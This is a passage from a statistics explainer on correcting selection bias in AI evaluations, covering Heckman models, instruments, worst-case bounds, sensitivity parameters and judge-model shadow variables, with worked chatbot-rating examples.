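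### Why the correction needs an instrument

The random prompt in the coding assistant example is a selection instrument, a variable that must affect whether the evaluator observes a case but must not affect the case's outcome. The second requirement is called an exclusion restriction. Without the prompt, the company would have only one response rate, 10%, and one average, 68.8, and it couldn't tell how much of the 68.8 was bias.

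Other recorded features are a poor substitute. If experienced users respond more often, λ varies with experience. But experience may also affect how useful people find the assistant, so the regression has to separate the two effects. If f is a straight line, it can do this only because λ is slightly curved. As the response rate rises from 16% to 84%, λ falls from 1.53 to 0.29, but it stays within 0.11 of a straight line in g. Multiplied by a ρσ of 5, that is about half a point on a 100-point scale. The correction would therefore depend on detecting a half-point bend and being sure that selection caused it.

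Statisticians call this overlap between predictors collinearity. *Foul or Fair?* (Puhani, 1997), a survey of simulation studies, advises analysts to check for it before choosing a method. If there is little collinearity, Puhani prefers the joint likelihood and finds that the two-step method also gives reasonable results. If there is a lot, the most robust of the simple methods is an ordinary regression on the observed cases. That regression is still biased, but a correction based on nearly collinear predictors can be unstable enough to make the estimate worse.

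A second criticism is that the correction assumes normally distributed errors. Arabmazar and Schmidt showed in 1982 that if the errors are not normal, the estimates can stay wrong however large the sample is. In their calculations for a related model, the bias in an estimated average was minimal when 75% of the data were complete, but substantial in almost all cases when less than half were. User ratings are usually less than half complete. Cook and colleagues add that the assumption generally can't be tested without a valid instrument, because an analyst has to know f before examining how the errors are distributed around it.

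An instrument makes the correction less dependent on normality, but may not remove that dependence. The company observed response rates of 50% and 10% and had to extrapolate to 100%. If u followed a uniform distribution and ε still rose in proportion to it, the same two averages would imply a true average of 58, not 60. A prompt that got nearly everyone to respond would leave much less to extrapolate.

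Defenders of the method say it works well when it has a valid instrument. According to Cook and colleagues, in simulations it then commonly performs surprisingly well, even with non-normal errors. Evidence from outside simulations is more mixed. In the 1980s, Lalonde compared closely related corrections with the results of randomised job-training experiments. The corrected estimates were closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression estimates were, but they often still differed substantially and changed with the choice of variables in the selection equation. *Is the Magic Still There*, which examines research on criminal sentencing, concludes that the correction can be appropriate but that researchers first have to understand the source and size of the bias.

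Analysts can't create an instrument by leaving a variable out of the outcome equation. Cook and colleagues note that if the variable affects the outcome, the result can be worse than with no correction. When there is no valid instrument, they recommend setting ρ to several plausible values, instead of estimating it, and reporting how the answer changes.

### Howe's simulations

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with weighting. Howe trained groups of five neural networks to predict an outcome that followed a wavy curve plus normally distributed noise with a spread of 0.5. Each training pool had 2,000 cases, and the networks saw outcomes for about half of them. Outcomes at one end of the curve were much less likely to be observed, and the correlation between the unrecorded causes of selection and the noise was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Half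 of the simulations had an instrument. Howe ran each setting eight times and tested the predictions on new, unfiltered cases.

The table shows what share of new outcomes fell within intervals meant to contain 90% of them, in the regions where observation was least likely and with a correlation of 0.9.

| Instrument? | Method | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No correction | 64.4% |
| Yes | Weighting with the exact probabilities | 43.1% |
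| Yes | Heckman, two-step | 88.9% |
| Yes | Heckman, joint likelihood | 89.1% |
| No | No correction | 28.8% |
| No | Heckman, two-step | 40.3% |
| No | Heckman, joint likelihood | 84.7% |

With the instrument, the two-step method reduced the average bias of the predictions from 0.441 to 0.002. Weighting raised it to 0.678, even though Howe supplied the true probabilities of selection, which no real evaluator would have. As in the coding assistant example, this happened because the largest weights go to the cases that passed the filter despite a low probability of selection, and those cases have the most unusual noise. Howe also tested a network with the same structure as the Heckman model but with ρ fixed at zero. Its coverage was only 69.3%, so the gain came from modelling the correlation rather than from the extra selection equation. When the true correlation was zero, the uncorrected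 methods worked well.

The 84.7% coverage for the joint likelihood without an instrument is misleading. Its predictions had an average bias of 0.582, more than the spread of the noise, and it estimated a correlation of 0.14 when the true value was 0.9. The five networks' predictions differed enough to make the intervals wide, and the wide intervals contained most outcomes despite the bias. The two-step method had a larger bias, 0.778, and narrower intervals, so its coverage reflected this error.

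Without the instrument, the uncorrected networks' coverage also fell, from 64.4% to 28.8%. The instrument had brought in some cases for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which weakened the selection bias. The two-step method's 40.3% coverage without an instrument should therefore be compared with 28.8%, an improvement of about 12 percentage points. With an instrument, the improvement was about 24 points.

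A neural network is also flexible enough to make f imitate λ, and fitting by joint likelihood then puts the selection bias into the outcome equation. In one preliminary run, the estimated correlation ρ fell to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Howe fixed this by holding ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 rounds of training, but recommends the two-step method as the default because it doesn't need this adjustment.

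These simulations favour the correction because Howe generated the data with normal errors and a valid instrument. A second set of tests used real tables of Californian house prices and wine quality ratings, whose errors need not be normal. Howe hid half of the outcomes using a rule that depended on the recorded features, the part of the outcome that those features couldn't predict, and an artificial random instrument. Howe had the complete tables and so could check every method against the truth.

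| Method | Calibration error, housing | Calibration error, wine |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Weighting with the exact probabilities | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| Gaussian process (another uncorrected method) | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Heckman, two-step | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| Trained on the complete data | 0.026 | 0.049 |

Calibration error measures how far the intervals' actual coverage is from the intended coverage, again in the regions where observation was least likely. The two-step method did best among those that used only the filtered data, but its 90% intervals covered only 77.5% of outcomes for housing and 64.1% for wine. Some uncorrected methods matched or beat those figures by making their intervals too wide everywhere. The Gaussian process's intervals, for example, covered 98.0% of outcomes in well-sampled parts of the housing data. The correction seems to tolerate realistic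 errors to some extent, although Howe again gave it an instrument that was valid by construction.

### Benchmark tables without an instrument

Howe also applied the model to real AI evaluations. Papers with Code was a website that collected benchmark results from research papers until it closed in 2025. Authors choose which benchmarks to report, so whether a score is missing from its tables may depend on the score itself. For each task, Howe took the eight most-reported datasets and measured a method's ability by its scores on other datasets. The outcome equation predicted each score from that ability and the dataset. The selection equation used the same two variables to predict whether the authors had reported the score, so there was no instrument.

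In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation ρ was exactly 1 or −1. Taken literally, this would mean that the unrecorded reasons for reporting a score perfectly predict how surprising the score is. It's much more likely that the data couldn't determine ρ, and the fitting procedure moved the estimate to the limit of its permitted range.

The remaining estimates conflict. For methods tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the estimated correlation between reporting a result on the relabelled version, ImageNet-ReaL, and doing unexpectedly well on it was 0.87, with a standard error or similar margin of 0.09. That would fit a tendency to publish flattering scores. For machine translation it was −0.90, which would mean that researchers tend to publish scores that make their methods look worse than expected. Reporting habits could differ between fields, but the simulations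 show how wrong such estimates can be without an instrument. Howe presents the results as a warning about method, not as measurements of reporting bias.

### Possible instruments in AI evaluation

**Randomised rating prompts** are the most promising candidate, because the evaluator controls who sees them. Opinion polling has a close parallel. In 2022, pollsters in Wisconsin offered some people, chosen at random, $30 to respond. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) describes methods that use such offers and allow for a person's answer affecting whether they respond. One method weights each response using its estimated probability. It sets the effect of the answer on responding to the value that leaves the offer unrelated to the answers after weighting.

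This can separate the three chatbots whose 360 ratings were identical. Suppose a randomly shown prompt multiplies every user's odds of leaving a rating by ten:

| True quality | Good ratings without the prompt | Good ratings with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 56% |
| 44% | 44% | 44% |
| 20% | 44% | 36% |

The prompt brings in more of the users who are usually silent. If they are happier than those who rate unprompted, the share of good ratings rises.

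The method assumes that the prompt affects satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same way. If a prompt raised the response rate among the 44% chatbot's satisfied users from 3.6% to 30.5%, but among its dissatisfied users only to 18.9%, the ratings would exactly match those of the 80% chatbot. Bailey warns that an instrument of this kind can produce a worse estimate than ordinary weighting. The exclusion restriction fails if the prompt annoys people into giving lower ratings or a reward makes them feel generous. Showing the prompt after the conversation ends at least prevents it from changing the conversation.

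Bailey applied these methods to a 2019 survey of American adults and estimated support for Donald Trump in the Midwest at 10 percentage points above the conventionally weighted figure. That difference could reflect real selection or a faulty instrument. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues could check their estimates against administrative records for the full population. Random payments revealed substantial bias in their survey of labour market conditions, but existing corrections gave ranges too wide to be useful or answers far from the truth. Payments and reminder emails had changed the mix of respondents in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with Heckman's use of a single error term, u, for each person's willingness to respond. A model with two dimensions of willingness gave narrower ranges that were closer to the truth. An evaluator who uses both pop-up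 prompts and follow-up emails may therefore need more than the standard correction.

**Reviewer assignment** could serve as an instrument where reviewers may skip answers. If a company assigns answers at random and some reviewers skip more than others, the assignment affects whether an answer gets a grade. Howe lists the annotator among the natural instruments in machine learning. However, reviewers also differ in how strictly they grade. Suppose one reviewer grades 60% of the assigned answers and another grades 40%, and neither skips for reasons related to quality. Their average grades are 60 and 63 only because the second reviewer is more generous. The Heckman correction would treat this gap as an effect of selection and give an estimated true average of 54. A three-point difference in generosity would cause a six-point error, because the correction magnifies any gap in average grades when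 the response rates are this close.

The company could measure each reviewer's generosity by having everyone grade some of the same answers, with no skipping allowed. It could also have the assigned reviewer decide whether an answer gets graded and someone else grade it. Either way, the correction assumes that some reviewers skip more readily than others but that they all tend to skip the same kinds of answers. It would fail if one reviewer avoided long answers and another avoided upsetting ones.

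**Random time limits** might help with evaluations of AI agents, because evaluators often stop runs after a set time. A longer limit lets more runs finish and reveals more outcomes. But if the agent knows the limit, it may rush or choose a simpler approach, and the limit then affects the outcome directly. The limit also has a direct effect if extra time lets the agent improve an answer it would otherwise have submitted. The exclusion restriction is plausible only if the agent doesn't know the limit, works the same way until the cutoff and stops by itself when it has finished. Even then, the evaluator never sees the results of runs that would outlast the longest limit, and has to rely on the assumed error distribution for those runs. The estimand must also be performance without a time limit. If it is success within an hour, a run that takes longer is a failure, not a missing outcome.

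**Dataset release dates** are one of Howe's suggestions for benchmark tables. Researchers can't report a score on a dataset that didn't exist when they wrote their paper, so the date affects which scores appear. Unlike a random prompt, the date is also correlated with many other things. Newer methods are usually better, so an analyst would have to adjust for a method's age. If a dataset was public before a model was trained, it may be in the training data, and developers may have tuned the model to do well on it. Both would raise the score directly, which violates the exclusion restriction. Howe also suggests the page limit of the conference or journal, which restricts how many results fit in a paper, but researchers may choose where to submit based on how good their results are.

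## What can be concluded without knowing how cases were filtered?

An evaluator with no valid instrument can't determine whether outcomes are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR) by comparing how well different models of the filter fit the data. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, some MAR model fits the observed data exactly as well. The evaluator can still calculate a range of possible values, or work out how strong the filter would have to be to overturn a claim.

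### Why fit cannot choose between models

The proof splits a fitted MNAR model into three parts: how often each pattern of missing values occurs, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones. Only the first two parts affect the fit, because nobody has seen the missing values. The third part comes entirely from the model's assumptions, so an analyst can replace it without changing the fit. In the example of 10,000 conversations and 360 ratings, the chatbot with 44.4% good conversations is a MAR counterpart of the one with 80%.

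The general recipe for finding a MAR counterpart does not always produce a MAR model. Molenberghs and colleagues fill in the missing values using the original model's overall distribution. Here, that would make 80% of the unrated conversations good and leave the rated ones at 44%, for a total of 78.7%. Satisfied users would still rate less often than dissatisfied ones, so the new model would not be MAR. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that the recipe always preserves the fit, but that with a single kind of gap, as here, it produces a MAR model only if the original model was already MAR. Otherwise the MAR model needs a different overall distribution, such as the 44.4% above. Morikawa and colleagues credit Robins and Gill with showing in 1997 that a MAR model with the same fit always exists when outcomes take finitely many values and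 the analyst puts no other restrictions on them.

If the analyst adds restrictions to a model, the data can contradict it. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives examples with two yes/no variables in which the assumed independences leave the model seven free parameters, one fewer than it would need to match every possible dataset. But rejecting one restricted missing-at-random model is not evidence that the data are missing not at random, because a less restricted missing-at-random model would fit.

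Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a survey taken four weeks before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. It asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know". Nine models of the missing answers put the share who would turn out and vote yes between about 74% and 89%, and the actual result was 88.5%. The simplest model, which assumed that answers were missing completely at random, gave 89.2% but fitted poorly. Four MNAR models fitted perfectly but gave different estimates. All four had the same MAR counterpart, which also gave 89.2%.

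Molenberghs and colleagues conclude that a missing-at-random (MAR) model was a sensible choice for the main analysis. But only the vote itself could show this, because the lower estimates fitted the survey equally well. This case is also weak evidence about chatbots, because undecided people stay silent for different reasons from users who can't be bothered to click.

### Bounds with no assumption about the filter

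The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of what incomplete data imply without any model of the filter in 1989. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, derive the basic result by splitting the average into observed and unobserved parts:

E[Y] = E[Y | R = 1] · P(R = 1) + E[Y | R = 0] · P(R = 0).

The data give everything on the right except E[Y | R = 0], the average among cases with no recorded outcome. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, that average must also be between 0 and 1. Substituting the two extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

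E[Y | R = 1] · P(R = 1) ≤ E[Y] ≤ E[Y | R = 1] · P(R = 1) + P(R = 0).

For the chatbot, the lower bound is 160 good ratings out of 10,000 conversations, or 1.6%, which would be correct if every unrated conversation were bad. The upper bound is 98%, which excludes only the 200 conversations with bad ratings. The distance between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, 96.4%, so it doesn't shrink as traffic grows. A narrower range requires an assumption, because every value between the bounds fits the ratings for some pair of response rates. Chen and colleagues show that for ratings on a scale from 1 to M, the distance between the bounds on the average is M − 1 times the missing share. If a fifth of users leave a rating from one to five stars, the bounds are 3.2 stars apart.

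Worst-case bounds are much more informative when few outcomes are missing. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the open-ended medical questions in HealMed, so bounds on its accuracy would be less than half a percentage point wide, though comparing two models means comparing two such ranges. In the Slovenian survey, the bounds were 69.4% and 90.4%, and the result fell between them. The bounds are useless for a folder of successful attacks because the missing share is unknown.

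### Assuming only a direction

The operator may not know how much more often dissatisfied users rate, but may be confident that they rate at least as often as satisfied users. The response ratio is then at least 1. Multiplying the odds among the ratings, 0.8, by this ratio gives true odds of at least 0.8, so quality is at least 44.4%. The range is now 44.4% to 98%, which rules out the possibility of a bad chatbot with a few loyal fans.

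This assumption is weaker than MAR, but it can be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that people with extreme opinions, good or bad, are the most likely to review products online. If the same is true of chatbot users, and a chatbot has many enthusiasts, satisfied users could rate it more often than dissatisfied ones.

Another option is to assume a limit on how much rated and unrated cases differ. Dominitz and Manski call this a bounded-variation assumption and apply it to election polls, where it limits how far non-respondents' preferences can be from respondents'. Suppose the operator assumes that the share of good conversations differs by at most 20 percentage points between the rated and unrated groups. Quality must then be between 25% and 64%. This range excludes the true 80% because the actual difference is 37 points. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less believable conclusions, a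 trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Measurements from an AI model can also narrow the range, by about 89% in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but this requires a further assumption about the measurements.

### Varying the strength of the filter

Sensitivity analysis replaces a single assumption about the filter with a range of them. The analyst describes the filter's strength by a sensitivity parameter, a number that the data can't reveal, and reports the answer for each plausible value. For the chatbot, let k be the dissatisfied users' response rate divided by the satisfied users'. Each good rating then represents k times as many conversations as each bad one, so

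quality = 160k / (160k + 200).

| k | Quality |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 1.25 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 55% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 61 | 98% |

The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds, and they show how extreme the filter would have to be to reach them. For quality to be 98%, every dissatisfied user would have to leave a rating and only one in 61 satisfied users could. Morandi and Viswanathan's typical range, in which dissatisfied users are 1.5 to 6 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, gives a quality between 55% and 83%.

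We can also start from a claim and find the value of k at which it fails. The raw ratings suggest that most conversations are bad. That claim holds at k = 1 but fails at k = 1.25, its breakdown value, so a slight tendency for dissatisfied users to rate more often is enough to overturn it. The claim that most conversations are good requires k to be above 1.25. For at least 75% to be good, k must be at least 3.75, and for at least 90%, it must be at least 11.25. Readers who disagree about k can still agree on which claims depend on it.

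An operator can also combine this method with weighting by applying the formula within each topic and then weighting the results. In the earlier two-topic example, weighting alone gave 55% when the truth was 74%. With the formula added, setting k to 2 gives 67%, 3 gives the correct 74%, and 5 gives 81%, but the operator still wouldn't know that 3 was the right value.

### Other sensitivity parameters

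A ratio of response rates works well for good and bad conversations, but many outcomes have more than two values. Exponential tilting handles these by reweighting the observed distribution:

P(Y = y | R = 0) ∝ exp(αy) · P(Y = y | R = 1).

When α is zero, observed and missing outcomes have the same distribution. When α is positive, high values are more common among missing outcomes than observed ones, as *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2022) explains for patients who miss a clinical assessment. When there are only two possible outcomes, exp(α) is the odds of a good outcome among unrated cases divided by the odds among rated cases. For the chatbot this ratio is 5.4, close to its k of 5 because both response rates are low.

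Suppose equal numbers of users give one, two, three, four and five stars, for an average of 3. If exp(α) is 2, each extra star doubles the relative weight, and the average among silent users is 4.2. This kind of tilt shifts the distribution in only one direction, so it can't describe a filter that favours both angry and delighted users.

An advantage of tilting is that the sensitivity parameter α doesn't appear in the distribution of the observed data, so changing α doesn't change the model's fit. *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (2018) uses this property to check a model's fit separately from varying α. In Heckman's model, changing the correlation between the error terms does change the fit, so a wrong assumption about the shape of the errors can look like evidence about the filter.

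The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly the filter can depend on the outcome without assuming a particular form for that dependence. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) defines it by comparing the odds of observing a case given its features and outcome with the odds given its features alone. The ratio of the two must be between 1/Λ and Λ. Setting Λ to 1 means assuming the data are missing at random (MAR). Larger values weaken the restriction, which disappears as Λ goes to infinity.

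For the chatbot, the overall odds of a rating are 0.037. The odds are 1.8 times lower for satisfied users and almost exactly 3 times higher for dissatisfied ones. With a Λ of 3, quality could be anywhere from 16% to 80%, which just includes the true value. With a Λ of 2, the range is 23% to 71%, which excludes it. The lower bounds are so low because the model doesn't assume which group rates more often. Adding the assumption that dissatisfied users rate at least as often as satisfied ones raises both lower bounds to 44%.

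These ranges leave out sampling error. Zhao and colleagues account for it by resampling the data many times and finding the lowest and highest weighted estimates for each resample. Their interval runs from a low percentile of the lowest estimates to a high percentile of the highest. In large samples, the interval contains the whole range with at least the chosen probability.

Clinical trials often use a simpler method called delta adjustment. Analysts first fill in the missing outcomes as if they were MAR, then shift the filled-in values by a fixed amount, delta. They increase delta until it reaches the tipping point, where the trial's conclusion changes. Suppose a drug's benefit disappears only if patients who dropped out did ten points worse than similar patients who stayed. If doctors consider even five points unlikely, the conclusion is fairly safe. For the chatbot, the same calculation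 starts by assuming that 44.4% of unrated conversations are good, and the overall share reaches 50% if that figure is 5.8 points higher. Delta adjustment is a kind of sensitivity analysis. Zhao and colleagues note that the methodology standards of the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American funder of medical research, require a sensitivity analysis for missing data.

### How a modest correlation causes a large error

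The filter's strength can also be expressed as a correlation. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a plain average as the product of three terms:

observed average − true average = ρ · √((1 − f) / f) · σ.

Here f is the share of cases with an observed outcome, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across all cases, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and whether the evaluator observes it. This ρ differs from Heckman's, which was a correlation between two error terms. The identity is the earlier covariance formula rewritten.

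For the chatbot, f is 0.036, so the middle term is 5.17. The standard deviation is 0.4, and the correlation between quality and rating is −0.17. The product of all three is −0.36, which is the difference between 44% and 80%. A correlation of −0.17 is stronger than it sounds because, as Meng warns, correlations between yes/no variables often can't get near 1 or −1. With this response rate and quality, the correlation would be only −0.39 even if every rating came from a dissatisfied user.

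Meng also converts the correlation into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give the same mean squared error. It is approximately

f / ((1 − f) · ρ²),

which for the chatbot is 1.3. The 360 ratings are therefore about as accurate as one or two ratings from randomly chosen users. The number of ratings doesn't appear in the formula, so a million conversations with the same response rates would also be worth 1.3.

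Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, for which a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

An analyst can't estimate ρ from the sample, because everyone in it responded. But an election later reveals the true average, so Meng suggests using ρ from past elections to form expectations about ρ in the next election. If users' rating habits were stable, a chatbot's operator who learned the true quality in one period could similarly use that period's ρ to form expectations about later periods.

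### Omitted variables in language-model evaluation

Evaluators often want to know how a model will perform on cases that differ from their labelled test cases. They can weight the labelled cases to resemble the new ones, but only on features they have measured. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) puts an upper limit on the error that unmeasured features can cause. Some of these features, such as who wrote a text, are not in the text. Others are in the text but are lost when software converts it into numbers. The same approach applies to filtered data if evaluators treat the cases that passed the filter as the labelled cases and the full population as the new ones.

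Their starting point is the doubly robust estimate, which combines weights with predictions of the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. The error from omitted variables is at most

ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The data determine σ, the typical error in predicting the loss from the measured features, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three quantities are sensitivity parameters. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables would explain, and C_D² is the proportional increase they would cause in the average squared weight. ρ measures how strongly the omitted variables' effects on the loss and on the weights are correlated.

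We can check the formula against the chatbot example. With no measured features, ν is 1, and σ among the ratings is 0.497. If the omitted variable is satisfaction itself, C_Y and ρ are both 1 and C_D is 0.716. The product of these five values is 0.356, so in this case the bound equals the actual error of 36 points.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, and on two altered versions of it. One changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic needed for a solution. They treated the original problems as the labelled cases and estimated performance on the altered ones. The doubly robust estimate overstated performance on both versions, and by more on the one with changed logic. When they raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the worst-case estimate eventually matched the true performance.

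Since they knew the true performance, they could find the strength at which the two matched. That strength was much larger for the problems with changed logic, as one would expect. They also compared several ways of turning the problems into features, and omitted variables seemed to matter least when GPT-4.1 itself supplied the features. The experiment shows that some setting of the parameters accounts for the error, but not that an evaluator, who normally doesn't know the true performance, could have chosen that setting beforehand.

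In their other experiments, they trained models to do well in the worst case. On sentences labelled for positive or negative emotion, performance in the new setting improved most when the product ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8. When they trained on Reddit comments to detect hate speech on another site, Gab, the best value was about 0.06. Larger values eventually made performance worse on both tasks. The best values differed more than tenfold, so there is no obvious default.

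### Acting on a wide range

The usual complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to act on. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces this complaint to the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a conservative analysis of survey non-response in 1954 but by 1977 considered the resulting error limits too large to be useful. Many researchers still think a study is useful only if it produces a single number. Dominitz and Manski add that some people call an analysis with no assumptions "nihilistic" because it ignores credible information.

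Their reply is that it isn't nihilistic when researchers know little about why data are missing, and that a single number would then express unjustified confidence. Manski also argues that a decision-maker needn't choose one value from the range. A possible rule is minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best choice, is smallest. Suppose the operator can replace the chatbot, at no cost, with another that is known to satisfy users 70% of the time:

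| Assumption | Range for current quality | Largest loss from keeping it | Largest loss from replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% to 98% | 68 points | 28 points |
| Dissatisfied users rate at least as often | 44% to 98% | 26 points | 28 points |
| k is between 1.5 and 6 | 55% to 83% | 15 points | 13 points |

The rule recommends replacing the chatbot in the first and third rows and keeping it in the second. Keeping it is correct because its true quality is 80%. An operator can therefore act on a wide range, but the decision may depend on the assumptions as much as an estimate would. A narrower range can still lead to the wrong choice, even when it contains the true quality.

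People can choose sensitivity parameters to suit their case. The chatbot's developer could set k to 10 and report 89%, while a competitor could set it to 1 and report 44%. Averaging over a probability distribution for k doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose the distribution, and Dominitz and Manski object that analysts usually have little basis for doing so. Meng's use of past elections partly answers this objection, but only where the truth eventually becomes known.

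A more widely available safeguard is comparing the parameter with the effect of a measured variable. *Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption* (2022) gives an example in which a parameter value means that an unobserved variable affects the log odds half as much as an observed one. In the two-topic example, users rated one topic five times as often as the other, so the operator could consider values of k up to 5, assuming that satisfaction affects rating no more than topic does. Lin and colleagues suggest deliberately hiding a measured feature and calculating how large the sensitivity parameters would need to be to account for its absence.

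Such a comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't set a limit, because satisfaction is often why people click, and its effect could easily be larger than that of any feature in the log. The operator can at least fix the range for k before seeing the ratings. An operator who had committed to values from 1.5 to 6 would have to report 55% to 83%, and couldn't switch to 10 just because the result looked better.

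## Can a second measurement of every case stand in for the missing outcomes?

The chatbot's operator can't determine from the ratings alone how much more often dissatisfied users rate. But the operator also has the text of all 10,000 conversations, and a judge model could mark each one as satisfactory or not, including the 9,640 that no user rated. The judge's verdict is a shadow variable if it is informative about satisfaction and, among equally satisfied users with the same recorded features, is unrelated to who leaves a rating. In symbols, with Z for the verdict, Z must be dependent on Y given X, and independent of R given Y and X.

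*On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2015) gives an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. The researchers were missing some of the teachers' assessments they wanted, but had a parent's report for every child. Parents and teachers tend to agree somewhat, but a parent's opinion is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds once we account for the teacher's own opinion and the child's recorded characteristics.

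A shadow variable tracks satisfaction and is related to rating only through satisfaction, whereas a selection instrument, such as a randomly shown rating prompt, changes who rates without affecting satisfaction. d'Haultfoeuille (2008), in *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection*, argues that instruments are hard to find when the outcome itself drives selection. For example, people who have taken drugs may refuse to answer a survey question about it. Local drug prices could then serve as a shadow variable, because they affect drug use but probably not willingness to answer.

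### Two equations for two response rates

Suppose the judge approves 75% of the conversations that users would call good and 30% of those they would call bad. The operator doesn't know these figures but can count the following:

| | Rated good | Rated bad | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 120 | 60 | 6,600 |
| Judge rejects | 40 | 140 | 3,400 |

Let each good rating represent *a* conversations, including its own, and each bad rating *b*. If the verdict is unrelated to who rates among equally satisfied users, the same *a* and *b* apply to both rows:

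120a + 60b = 6,600

40a + 140b = 3,400

The solution is a = 50 and b = 10, so satisfied users rate 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%. This gives 160 × 50 = 8,000 good conversations, the correct 80%. The judge's approval rates also distinguish the three chatbots with identical ratings. It would approve 66% of conversations with the chatbot that has 80% good conversations, 50% with the one that has 44%, and 39% with the one that has 20%.

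The operator can also do the calculation with the judge's error rates. Among rated conversations, the judge approved 75% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If the same rates hold for unrated conversations, the overall approval rate of 66% must equal 0.75q + 0.30(1 − q), so

q = (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.75 − 0.30) = 80%.

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models.

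The judge's own approval rate is 14 points too low, but this can be corrected because we can work out from the ratings how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. With the same verdicts, weighting by verdict gives 52% and prediction-powered inference gives 60%. Both are less accurate here because neither accounts for the effect of satisfaction itself on who rates.

The method needs a record of the unrated conversations and some ratings of each kind, so it can't work on a dataset that contains only successful attacks.

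### A judge that can barely tell good from bad

If the judge approved 60% of good conversations and 60% of bad ones, the equations would be 96a + 120b = 6,000 and 64a + 80b = 4,000. Both simplify to 4a + 5b = 250, which already follows from the ratings representing 10,000 conversations, so all three chatbots would fit again.

A judge only slightly better than chance gives a single answer, but that answer may be too imprecise to use. The formula for q divides by the difference between the judge's approval rates for good and bad conversations. In the example, that difference is 0.45, and with 360 ratings the standard error is about 6 percentage points. If the judge approved 55% of good conversations and 45% of bad ones, the standard error would be roughly 33 points.

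Ordinary confidence intervals can hide the problem of a weak shadow variable. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) simulated shadow variables of different strengths and estimated the filter's strength, meaning how strongly the outcome affected the chance of observing it. One method gives confidence sets that stay valid when the shadow variable is weak, but they may be unbounded, meaning that the data put no limit on the filter's strength in at least one direction. With 8,000 cases, 89% of the 95% sets were bounded when the shadow variable's correlation with the relevant part of the outcome was 0.5, but only 7% were when it was 0.05. Ordinary 95% intervals were always bounded, but at the lower correlation they contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

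Bücker also re-examined a 2013 study, co-written by Bücker, of loan applications to a German bank. Of the 9,780 applicants, the bank had accepted 4,000 and knew the repayment records of only those. The study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had almost no effect on acceptance, but it hardly predicted default either. The study estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for people who would repay than for similar people who would default. Bücker's nominal 95% interval for that figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

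### Five stars and a yes/no judge

When the outcome is either good or bad, any association between the judge's verdict and satisfaction is enough, in principle, for the verdicts to stand in for the missing outcomes. For this case, Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015) count five unknowns and five equations in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*. A five-star scale is harder because each rating has its own unknown response rate, and a yes/no judge supplies only two equations for the five rates.

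The general requirement, called completeness, is that the judge must distinguish the outcome levels well enough that only one set of response rates fits the data. It needs at least as many possible verdicts as there are outcome levels, and its pattern of verdicts for one level can't be a combination of its patterns for the others. Even a judge with a five-point scale fails if it scores three-star and four-star conversations alike.

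Chen and colleagues drop this requirement but still assume that, given the outcome and recorded features, the measurement is unrelated to who rates. They call any such measurement a weak shadow variable. They find every average compatible with the equations instead of solving for a single answer.

Suppose users can give one, two or three stars, and a yes/no judge approves 6,200 of 10,000 conversations:

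| Stars | True number of conversations | Ratings received | Ratings where the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 40 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 200 | 160 |

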